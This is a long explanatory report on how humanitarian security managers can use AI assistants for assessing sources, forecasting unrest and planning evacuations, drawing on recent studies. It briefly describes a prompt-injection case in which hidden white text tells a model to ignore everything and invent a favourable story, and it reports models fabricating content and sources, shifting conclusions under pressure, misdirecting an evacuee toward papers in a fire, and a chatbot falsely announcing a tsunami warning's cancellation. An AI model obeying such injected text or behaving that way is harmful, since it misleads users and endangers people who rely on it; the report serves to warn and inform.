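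Knowing who is behind a source is harder. Suppose a local radio station reports that the northern road is safe. The station belongs to the governor's cousin, and the governor has promised voters a safe road. A local charity that used to report kidnappings has stopped because its permit is up for renewal. Everyone in town may know this, but none of it appears in the radio report or on the charity's website. The manager could keep a short note on who owns each regular source, whom it depends on and how it gets its information. The assistant could then be given these notes along with the documents, though some notes will be too sensitive to put into an outside product.

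Sources can also contain instructions aimed at the assistant. Kanoulas describes a document with hidden white text telling the model to ignore everything else and invent a favourable story. A human reader wouldn't see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the document, and it may change the answer.

### Describing the situation and judging what it means

Assistants are good at turning notes into an orderly description. Among possible uses, ACCORD's project lists daily or weekly security overviews that software would build from source extracts using a fixed template. A template makes it easy to compare one week with the next, but it can also lead the assistant to fill in a section for which it has no information. In one of Kanoulas's hypothetical examples, a model that has to complete a section on recent events invents a peace treaty. A good template lets the assistant write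 "nothing found" when the sources contain nothing relevant to a section.

It is easy to mistake a lack of reports for a lack of incidents. Suppose the northern district's only journalist left in March, and local media reported nine robberies there over the winter and two in the spring. An assistant working from those reports will probably describe an improvement. The journalist's departure may explain the whole decline, and the manager now knows less about the district than before. An assistant could take the departure into account if somebody told it, but it has no particular reason to ask.

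Researchers who compile country-of-origin information only describe the situation. ACCORD and its partners keep research separate from decisions so that nobody collects evidence to support an outcome already chosen. The security manager also has to tell her director what the situation means for sixty particular people.

An assistant given a description of the organisation can list possible consequences, but much of the relevant knowledge is private. A closed bridge might be a nuisance for most staff but a serious danger for one driver, whose only other route passes through a town where his family has a feud. The driver told his manager this in confidence, so she should not paste it into a commercial chatbot.

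The wording of the manager's request matters too. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether fourteen leading models reached correct conclusions from data and whether they kept to them under pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure, so choosing the model with the best test scores may not protect her. If she asks for reasons to keep the northern office open, she may get a persuasive argument and mistake it for an assessment. As with the fuel shortage, she should ask neutrally and leave out which answer the director prefers.

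### Checking a draft against intelligence standards

Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the written analysis standard for US intelligence agencies, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their judgements and consider alternatives. They should also be objective and independent of political considerations. A security manager can use the same points to check an assistant's draft.

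An AI assistant can appear to meet analytic standards for a country assessment without meeting them. If an analyst asks for a confidence level, it can write "moderate confidence, based on several sources" when all those sources copied one press release. If she asks for alternative explanations, it can supply two that nobody would believe. To check the sourcing, she has to open the sources and see whether they are independent. To check the alternatives, she can ask what evidence would make each one more likely than the main explanation, and whether anybody has looked for it.

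Intelligence staff face the same problem of checking a model's work. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a short research proposal from a US Air Force intelligence staff, asks how to verify that this work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. It offers no test, but notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may make up its sources. It adds that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

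Researchers have tested models on a related kind of report, the cyber threat report. In one stage of *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models draft these reports, which are assessed partly against human experts' criteria. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, describes the results of what appears to be the same test. Models could produce structured drafts while sorting and searching material, but none could write a report that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind an attack and what technical infrastructure the attackers used.

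That result may not carry over to country assessments, which need less technical detail. But working out who is behind an attack is much like working out who is behind a roadblock, since those responsible often have reasons to hide their role. The review also criticises researchers for treating drafted reports as verified intelligence. One remedy it describes is to have the model review its own draft for political balance and factual consistency, which improved quality on topics prone to bias. This self-check can catch a contradiction in the text, but it cannot detect that the charity has stopped reporting kidnappings.

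Whoever writes the draft, readers should be able to tell what somebody observed, what the writer inferred from it and what the writer thinks it means for the organisation. In the invented paragraph below, the facts come with a source and a date, "we infer" introduces a conclusion from those facts, and "in our judgement" introduces what they mean for the organisation. An assistant could have found the roads office's notice, but the driver's observation and the news about the journalist had to come from staff.

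> The provincial roads office closed the northern bridge on 3 May, according to its notice that day. Our driver saw barriers there on 5 May. We infer that cars from the northern office must now use the river road to reach the airport, because our map shows no other route. We have seen no reports of robbery on the river road since March, but the only journalist who covered it left that month, so we do not know whether it is safe. In our judgement, the northern office can no longer count on getting staff to the airport on the day of a warning. We would change that view if the bridge reopened, or if a daylight test drive took less than four hours and met no trouble.

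## Can AI assistants judge how likely an event is?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on general questions about the news. Ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT were probably a few months behind. There is less evidence about forecasts of coups, riots and armed conflict, and most of it comes from older models.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless the question has a clear answer. If the security manager asks whether there will be trouble after the election, two colleagues can look at the same broken windows and disagree about whether they count as trouble. A better question is whether the airport will cancel all commercial flights for at least 24 hours in election week.

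Researchers usually score forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If there is no coup, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.49, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

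Forecasts should also be well calibrated, so that events given a 10% probability, for example, happen about one time in ten. But if an event is rare, a forecaster can be well calibrated, have an excellent Brier score and still be useless.

Suppose coups occur in 2% of cases, so 1,000 cases include 20 coups. A forecaster who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.02 on average, but never warns anyone. A second forecaster says 40% in 25 cases, of which 10 end in a coup, and 1% in the other 975, which include the remaining 10 coups. She is also well calibrated and gives a serious warning before half the coups, but her average score of about 0.016 is barely better.

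A test on real conflicts had the same result. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, could forecast whether deaths would rise sharply over the next two weeks. Deaths did rise sharply in 21% of the 310 cases, which came from five countries. The model correctly predicted between 39% and 68% of these escalations, depending on its instructions. After the researchers adjusted its stated confidence to fit the data, its Brier score was about 0.166 whatever the instructions, the same as if it had forecast a 21% chance every time.

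The version that caught the most escalations also raised many false alarms. Its published scores imply that it issued about 167 warnings, of which 44 were right. A security team choosing a forecasting tool should therefore check how many events it caught and how many of its alarms were false, as well as its average score.

### Why tests need events after the training data

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it about past events as if they were still in the future, which researchers call backtesting. But the model's training data may include the outcomes, so a test on last year's coups could measure recall rather than forecasting ability.

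The answer can leak in less obvious ways too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the forecast can be scored in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search results can reflect later events even when they are limited by date. A search for "wuhan" that allowed only pages from before December 2018 still gave prominence to the virology institute that became famous in the pandemic. The dates that developers give for the end of a model's training data can also be wrong by a few months.

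Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a coup happened, and a model with no memory of it would have given it a 20% chance, for a Brier score of 0.64 (lower is better). If half-remembered news pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16. That is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general rule for forecasts that leaked information pulls towards the truth.

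They also show that a common check for leaks is unreliable. Auditors often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, and treat better scores on the older events as a sign of leakage. But four of five leading models showed a similar pattern on questions that were all settled after their training ended. They could not have memorised those answers, and did better on the earlier questions because they had more information about the period close to the end of their training.

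According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters rested mostly on backtests, which ask about events that have already happened. Two large public tests use a safer method. They ask about events that have not happened yet, record the answers and wait for the outcomes.

### Results against expert forecasters

The first, ForecastBench, regularly collects new questions for AI systems and compares their forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The research group Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have seen answers that nobody knows yet. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the others from databases of information such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict events.

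*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round of ForecastBench in which superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close enough to the superforecasters that chance could explain the difference. In preliminary results for the database questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

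AI systems improved quickly on the market questions. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the benchmark compares human forecasts from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness. The institute uses statistics to estimate how the 2024 forecasters would have done on newer questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

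A more important objection for a security team is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, and that price is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. A system can therefore score well by staying close to it. The manager has no such price to give her assistant because there is no betting market on her airport road.

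The second test largely avoids this problem. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that research and answer questions without human help. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions between January and April (Metaculus, 2026). A team of ten paid experts, known as Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the team's combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots.

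The table shows the results for every season with a human team, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Negative scores mean the Pros did better, and zero would mean the two teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
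| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The bots' results against the Pros changed markedly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, after a year without clear progress. Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four of them did.

AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that anyone can enter. A bot was in first place on 20 August 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places at about that time, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

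Most of these systems are more elaborate than the assistant on the manager's laptop. They typically run many searches and combine several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which give a standard model a news summary and a short prompt. Only one of them finished in the top 20 in spring.

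The prompt is still worth copying. It requires four answers from the model before the probability: how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. The manager can check these answers for mistakes about the situation.

### Conflict, unrest and coups

The Metaculus questions covered topics as varied as Tesla's deliveries and elections, so a good score on them does not show that a system can forecast a riot. ForecastBench includes conflict questions based on ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two kinds of these questions. One asks whether a country will have more events of a certain type, such as protests in Sri Lanka, over 30 days than its 30-day average for the past year, and the other asks whether it will have more than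 ten times that average.

Neither is quite what a security manager needs. A month with more protests than usual may be peaceful, and a coup may involve very few recorded events. Tenfold jumps are presumably rare, so a forecaster who always rates them very unlikely will score well, like the forecaster who always gave coups a 2% chance.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested how well two language models from 2024 could predict whether conflict deaths would rise sharply in a given month. The 660 test cases came from 22 countries. In the first test, the models received only the country's name and the period. In the second, they also received the recent trend in the number of conflict events. Nemkova compared them with a simple statistical model that used recent figures on deaths and events but had no information about which country the figures came from. The F1 score in the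 table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations caught.

| Method | F1 score | F1 score with recent event counts added | Escalations caught in four heavily covered countries (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 0.402 | not applicable | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.374 | 0.252 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 | not applicable | 5 |

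The last column covers Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get a lot of English-language news coverage for each conflict event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in these countries, so it missed the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama made the opposite mistake in seven countries with little coverage, including Myanmar and South Sudan. It predicted escalation in all 210 cases there, so its warnings could not help an aid worker in South Sudan tell when escalation was more likely.

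Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into dangerous and safe ones instead of forecasting. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison was uneven. The statistical model had recent figures on deaths, the subject of the question, while the language models had at most a count of events. The study is good evidence against asking an assistant to forecast a conflict from memory, but it does not show how well a current model would do with a web search and the full figures.

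Earlier work also found that extra information did not always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 news summaries and recent death counts. With this information, its average error in forecasting monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia.

Humanitarian organisations already have specialised conflict forecasts that do not rely on chatbots. The Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University developed one of the best known, VIEWS, which uses machine learning to forecast violent conflict each month for up to three years ahead. For 2026, it projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*.

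VIEWS also makes mistakes. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines its forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The forecast divided the area into squares and predicted more than seven deaths in 19 of them, but only 7 squares had that many. It looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of VIEWS and the strongest 2026 models on the same places and months, though one would be very useful. Until then, the manager could start from the VIEWS forecast and ask her assistant what has changed since it was made. VIEWS does not forecast airport closures or week-long riots, so for those she could start from how often they have happened around past elections.

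### Forecasts inside a single war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied how models forecast a war as it unfolded. The models answered 42 questions spread across 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after their training data ended. At each moment, they received only news published up to then. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political questions that involved many actors and mixed signals.

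Their answers for 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel struck Iran, show how such signals can mislead. The news included a huge military build-up and reports of progress in talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash weighted the talks heavily and rated it more likely that Washington would put sanctions and diplomacy first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this much less likely because the build-up had become hard to reverse.

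Claude was right, but that is weak evidence that it is the better forecaster. The 42 questions all concern one war, so a model that expects escalation from the start will get many of them right together. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in benchmarks. A forecaster who assumes one candidate will win an election, and answers every related question accordingly, may rank first through a single lucky guess if that candidate wins.

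### Questions that begin with "if"

Many of the manager's questions are conditional, such as how likely the airport is to close if the opposition rejects the result. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and the institute is working on a new test.

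Meanwhile, she can check whether an assistant's answers fit together. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that the opposition rejects the result, a 25% chance that the airport closes if the opposition rejects it, and a 2% chance that the airport closes otherwise. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 9%. If the assistant gives 20% when she asks about the airport directly in a new chat, at least one of its numbers is wrong. Numbers that fit together could still all be wrong, but the check takes only a few minutes.

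An AI assistant can correctly predict where events are more likely without identifying what causes them. For example, offices with armed guards may suffer more robberies because organisations hire guards in dangerous districts. An assistant could correctly predict more robberies at guarded offices, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that dismissing the guards would make her own office safer.

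### People forecasting with an assistant

In the best-known experiment on people forecasting with an assistant, from 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. People with either of two assistants built on a leading model of the time were about a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This held even for the assistant that the researchers had designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events normally happen, so part of the benefit may have come simply from discussing the question.

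That result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, a good human forecaster could expect to improve on a model's forecast, but someone who adjusts a top system's forecast today could easily make it worse. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues for having superforecasters work with AI. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of a company that employs superforecasters, and it needs testing with current systems.

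The manager has the best reason to change an assistant's estimate when she has information it lacks. Suppose it estimates an 8% chance that the airport will close. If a friend in the control tower tells her the staff plan to strike on Thursday, she should raise the number. If 8% just feels low, she has less reason to change it. In either case, she should write down her own estimate before she sees the assistant's, so she can later check which was more accurate.

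### What an average score means in one crisis

A good average score is a reason to take a system's forecasts seriously on questions like those in the test, but it can't show whether 10% is the right number for this airport in this election week. Even if the airport closes, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

Even a long record of forecasts leaves a lot of doubt about how well a system judges rare events. Suppose a system gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of a coup, and the true chance is 5%. There is still about a 12% chance that two or fewer of them will have a coup, which would make the system look accurate or even too pessimistic. A security team would need several hundred cases to tell the two rates apart with any confidence. If the cases are elections, that is more than a manager will see in a lifetime.

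Giving extra weight to things staying as they are is normally good forecasting practice, but it could also make an AI system slow to recognise a crisis. The prompt for the Metaculus bots includes the advice that good forecasters do this, and 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournament for the second quarter of 2025 ended in "no".

The manager can test the assistant on her own area before the election. Each Monday, she could ask it for the chance that the mobile network will fail for more than an hour that week, that the northern bridge will be open on Friday, and that fuel will run out in town. After three months she would have about 40 forecasts to score. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an intelligence team around AI, recommends keeping every judgement exactly as the analyst made it, so that nobody can soften it in hindsight. The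 same rule should apply to the assistant's forecasts. If it does badly on bridges and phone networks, she has good reason to distrust its number for a coup as well, though a good record would not prove that it can foresee one.

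## Can AI assistants plan an evacuation?

An AI assistant can draft most of an evacuation plan, check its timetable and point out what is missing. It can't tell whether a road is open unless somebody has reported it. Directing people during an emergency is harder still. In one simulation, even a strong model failed to get about a third of the people to the exit in time on a difficult map.

### What an evacuation plan contains

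An evacuation plan has to cover more than vehicles and a road. The table lists the usual parts, what the security manager could ask an assistant to do in advance for each, and what a person still has to confirm.

| Part of the plan | What an assistant can do | What a person has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| People to move | compare the staff list with the leave calendar | who is in town, and whether their families are coming |
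| Triggers | replace vague wording with events that staff can observe | that staff would hear of the event in time |
| Assembly points | suggest criteria, such as parking space and two ways out | that the gate opens and the owner agrees |
| Routes | describe a main route and an alternative | that cars can use them today |
| Transport | count seats, luggage, fuel and driving hours | that the vehicles start and the drivers will come |
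| Documents | list passports, visas and permits that expire soon | where each passport is |
| Communications | draft messages in each language | that the phones and radios work |
| Medical needs | draft questions for staff | each person's needs, in confidence |
| Fallbacks | ask what happens if each part fails | that the shelter has food and water |

An evacuation trigger is an event or threshold, agreed in advance, at which the organisation moves people. Like a forecasting question, it needs precise wording, so "if the airline cancels its flights two days running" is better than "if security deteriorates". An assistant can find vague triggers in a draft and suggest replacements. The plan must also name the person who gives the order.

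Drafting messages in advance is probably one of the best uses of an AI assistant in evacuation planning. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, says most emergency managers write alerts poorly because they use jargon and leave things out. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026), which presents an evacuation app called BEACON, reports that over 80% of US wireless emergency alerts and state or county evacuation orders are only in English. About 25.7 million US residents have limited English. The security manager could have an assistant draft her ten most likely messages in three languages this month, and ask colleagues who speak those languages to correct them.

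Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists similar uses in a table, including message templates, training scenarios and shelter options. ASIS's *AI's Potential as a Natural Disaster Preparedness Tool* reproduces the table.

Evidence that an AI assistant drafts good evacuation plans doesn't show that it can safely give directions during an emergency. Someone can check a draft beforehand, for example by driving to the car park where it sends everyone and finding that it closed last year. A driver who gets a wrong direction during an emergency may have only a few seconds to question it.

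### Sixty people and six vehicles

Suppose all sixty staff have gathered at the northern office, 3.5 hours by road from the airport. They have six vehicles, each with seven passenger seats, so 42 people travel first and 18 wait for the vehicles to return. A curfew begins at 18:00. With the northern bridge closed, the river road adds 45 minutes to each of the three legs.

| | Normal route | With the detour |
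|---|---|---|
| First convoy leaves the office | 06:00 | 06:00 |
| First convoy reaches the airport | 09:30 | 10:15 |
| Vehicles return to the office | 13:00 | 14:30 |
| Second convoy reaches the airport | 16:30 | 18:45 |

A 45-minute detour makes the second convoy arrive 45 minutes after the curfew instead of 90 minutes before it, because the vehicles take the detour three times. The table also leaves out loading time. If unloading at the airport and loading again at the office take 45 minutes each, the 90-minute margin is gone even on the normal route.

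The same arithmetic gives deadlines for the decision. On the normal route, both trips fit before the curfew only if the first convoy leaves by 07:30. If it leaves between then and 11:00, the vehicles can return that day, but the last 18 people have to wait until the next. After 11:00, the vehicles can't get back before the curfew, so those 18 would spend the night without transport. After 14:30, nobody can reach the airport in time. If the trigger is an announcement that usually comes at noon, the plan should specify where people will sleep.

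An assistant can work all this out in seconds, preferably in a spreadsheet so that the manager can check the formulas. It can also raise questions that she may not have considered:

- Are the six drivers among the sixty? If so, the second trip carries 12 passengers, not 18, and the plan must cover how the drivers themselves get out.
- How many vehicles need to return? Three have enough seats for 18 people, but a breakdown would leave four people behind. Sending back four vehicles allows for one breakdown.
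- Who drives? With the detour, a driver on all three legs would be at the wheel for almost 13 hours. Relief drivers would need seats, and the first convoy has none to spare.
- When is the last flight? Arriving at 16:30 is no help if it left at 15:00.

The most useful question she can ask the assistant is how to avoid the second trip. Three more vehicles would get everyone to the airport by 09:30, or 10:15 with the detour. Alternatively, eighteen people whose work can wait could leave the week before the election. The assistant may never suggest either option if she asks it only to improve the timetable.

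She should also give it her own records instead of relying on its memory. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on wildfire tasks that did not include evacuation. When answering questions about past fires from memory, no model got more than 16% right, but with a tool for searching the database, every model got at least 88% right. Still, none could predict the next day's staffing at a fire better than simply repeating the current day's number.

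A similar rule works for travel times. If a driver took four hours yesterday, four hours is a better starting point than an assistant's guess. Gemini reportedly estimated that a group of climbers would need eight hours for Mount Shasta, and they needed rescuing more than a day later (Moon, 2026, *PSA*).

### What only someone on the spot can confirm

Suppose the airport road has a checkpoint, and the timetable works only if the vehicles can pass it three times. A report that it was open at dawn doesn't show that the timetable will work. The soldiers there may also let traders through but not aid workers, or foreigners but not local staff. An assistant with web search might find last night's official notice that the road is open, while the soldiers are turning cars back.

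Someone has to ask a person who can see the checkpoint, such as a driver who has just crossed or a shopkeeper beside the barrier. The assistant can prepare for that call by listing every assumption in the timetable, who could confirm it and how recent the answer must be. For the checkpoint, the question might be, "Are they letting our staff through in both directions, and when did you last see a car pass?" The manager and the director should also agree in advance what they will do if nobody answers.

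Routes from navigation software need the same check. According to *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance*, most commercial GPS services return routes that cross areas the user has set to avoid. An assistant that gets its routes from such a service could confidently repeat the error, so a person should compare the route with the no-go areas on a map.

### How models handled routes and a fire

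*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, January 2026) tested five models on route planning and emergency choices. For route planning, the models had to find a way from start to goal on simple maps made of text symbols, some with squares marked as unknown. In a separate multiple-choice task, they had to choose which way to go in a burning building. The hard version of this task mentioned important thesis papers elsewhere in the building. The researchers ran each task 100 times per model.

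| Model | Failures on the hardest fully known map | Failures on a map with no route except through unknown squares | Failures in the fire with thesis papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 44 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 54 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 33 times in the fire scenario. In 32 of those failures, it sent the person to the professor's office, where the papers were, and in the other it sent them to a server room that did not appear in the scenario. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, directed the person to the exit every time, although it couldn't draw a valid route on the harder maps. Working with maps and putting people's safety before their papers seem to be separate abilities, and an upgrade can improve one while making the other worse.

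The researchers repeated one prompt 100 times, so the 33% measures how consistently Gemini answered that prompt, not how often it would fail in real fires. Different wording might have produced no failures or many more. The result is still a good reason to keep passports and other documents packed in a bag by the door, so that no message needs to mention going back for them.

The unknown squares are the closest thing in the study to the checkpoint. Han and colleagues accepted two answers for the map in the table. A model could treat unknown squares as passable and draw a route through one, or treat them as blocked and report that no route existed. GPT-5 reported no route in 27 of its 100 runs and produced a route in most of the others. Two managers using the same model and map could therefore get opposite advice, one to go and the other to stay. Both answers were correct under their assumptions,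 so the manager should ask for those assumptions before she reads the route.

Models did worse with photographs. Han and colleagues showed twelve models five frames from a walk or drive and asked which way the camera had turned. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 64%, while random guessing would give about 50%, and the models often answered "right" regardless of the actual direction. In a smaller test, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to plan a robot's route to the back of a building from a photo. Most of their maps looked plausible but contained errors such as the wrong orientation or a path through an obstacle.

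All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5.4, on a task closer to giving live directions. In nine simulated towns, a model guided three people past twelve threats to an exit. The model had a view of the whole town from above, while the people, controlled by other copies of a model, could see only what was near them. Every person had a clear route at the start and 20 turns to get out.

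Because of the cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on only two towns, with stationary threats. In the harder town, with short individual messages, 57.7% of people reached the exit, 2.3% ran into a threat and 40% ran out of time. Longer messages describing the threats raised the share who got out to 65.6%. When everyone received the same broadcast, the best result was 54.6%.

Gonella and colleagues count running out of time as an acceptable fallback, because the person is unharmed when the simulation ends. But staff facing a curfew could be stuck on the road overnight if they ran out of time. Simulations ran out of time partly because the models, at least the two smaller ones in the study, sent people back and forth between the same two points.

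Moving threats made results much worse. For Gemma 3, one of the smaller models, the share of people who ran into a threat in the easy towns rose from 15.7% to 45.6%, even though the threats moved at random. The researchers did not test GPT-5.4 with moving threats. They conclude that these models are not reliable enough to work alone in a real evacuation and that people should still make the critical routing decisions.

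Individual messages worked better with all three models. This makes sense for a real convoy too, because a driver at the bridge needs different instructions from one already at the checkpoint. But the simulated people couldn't ask questions, and messages reached them instantly. A convoy on a failing phone network may do better with one short message that everyone agreed on the day before.

### Safety ratings for individual streets

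Some tools rate places instead of planning routes. *DangerMaps* (Oppenlaender, 2025) describes a prototype of the same name that divides a city into squares with 75-metre sides and colours each from red (unsafe) to green (safe). Each square's score, from 0 to 100, depends on the traveller's age and gender, and on whether they are travelling alone. The user can click a square for an explanation.

To produce a score, the software sends a language model the location, the date and time, nearby places from a map, government travel advice, and crime information from Wikipedia and the website Numbeo. Much of this information covers a whole city or country. One square may be green and the next yellow because of a bar on the corner or what the model associates with the district, rather than any record of robberies there. A 75-metre square looks far more exact than the information behind it, so the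 score may be precise but inaccurate, as Sheves feared.

Oppenlaender surveyed 26 people about what they worry about when they travel and how they research a destination. They mentioned robbery and theft most often. The survey helped design the tool, but it didn't test whether the red squares were more dangerous than the green ones. A useful test would compare the scores with later incident records, street by street. Until then, the manager could use such a map to choose which streets to ask her drivers about, but she should not send anyone on foot through a square just because it is green.

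### Simulated crowds and real people

Planners cannot expose office staff to a real fire to see how they react, so researchers have begun to use language models to simulate evacuees. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 600 office workers received up to five increasingly serious fire warnings. Each worker had a personality description and could evacuate, carry on or panic. All the conscientious workers evacuated, most of the neurotic ones panicked, and only 20% of the extraverted ones evacuated.

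Planning for an office of extraverts on this basis would be a mistake. Each profile set one trait high and the other four low, so the description of an extravert also included "careless", "distrustful" and "unintelligent". The neurotic workers' description included "anxious" and "nervous". The researchers set out to test whether a model acts on such adjectives, and the experiment shows that it does, but not that people with these personalities would behave that way in a fire.

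In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack in a public square. They found that 89.5% of simulated people who knew of a usable exit escaped, compared with 1.05% of those who did not. Much of this gap arises because the software let people travel only through places they had already seen, so someone who hadn't found an exit could not head for one. Showing staff the exits is good advice regardless of this result.

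Some researchers base their simulated people on real behaviour. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) draws on location data from before, during and after wildfires, surveys of residents, and experiments in which people chose routes through virtual fires. This should make the simulated people more realistic, but the real test is whether the model can predict an evacuation that the researchers did not use to build it.

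No government or humanitarian organisation appears to have published measured results from planning an evacuation with an AI assistant. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the nearest example, a pilot in which the researchers worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months on a simulation of its graduation ceremony. GPT-4.1 made decisions for about 13,000 simulated students, relatives and coordinators, while ordinary rules controlled how they moved.

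With an unused exit opened, 80% of the crowd got out in 23% less time. Moving the coordinators, which the emergency team had first considered, made little difference. The university sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review. It adopted proposals to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

The 23% is a difference between two simulations, and nobody has timed a real evacuation with the extra exit. The team compared the simulation with the crowd leaving an actual graduation, and three members judged that the patterns matched. That check is better than none, but people looking for their relatives after a ceremony may move differently from people fleeing a storm.

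When the researchers watched the real event, they saw that more than half of the people there were family and friends, and that the worst congestion came from students trying to find them. Their earlier simulations had not shown this. The security manager's timetable may also leave out families. It counts sixty staff, but if twenty of them refuse to leave without a spouse or children, six vehicles making two trips will not be enough. She can find out by asking the staff.

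### Wrong warnings in live emergencies

In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings across the Pacific. Authorities issued Hawaii's warning at 2.43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot on X, then posted that they had cancelled it at 3.23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), but the warning stayed in force until after 10.30 p.m. Four minutes after the false post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

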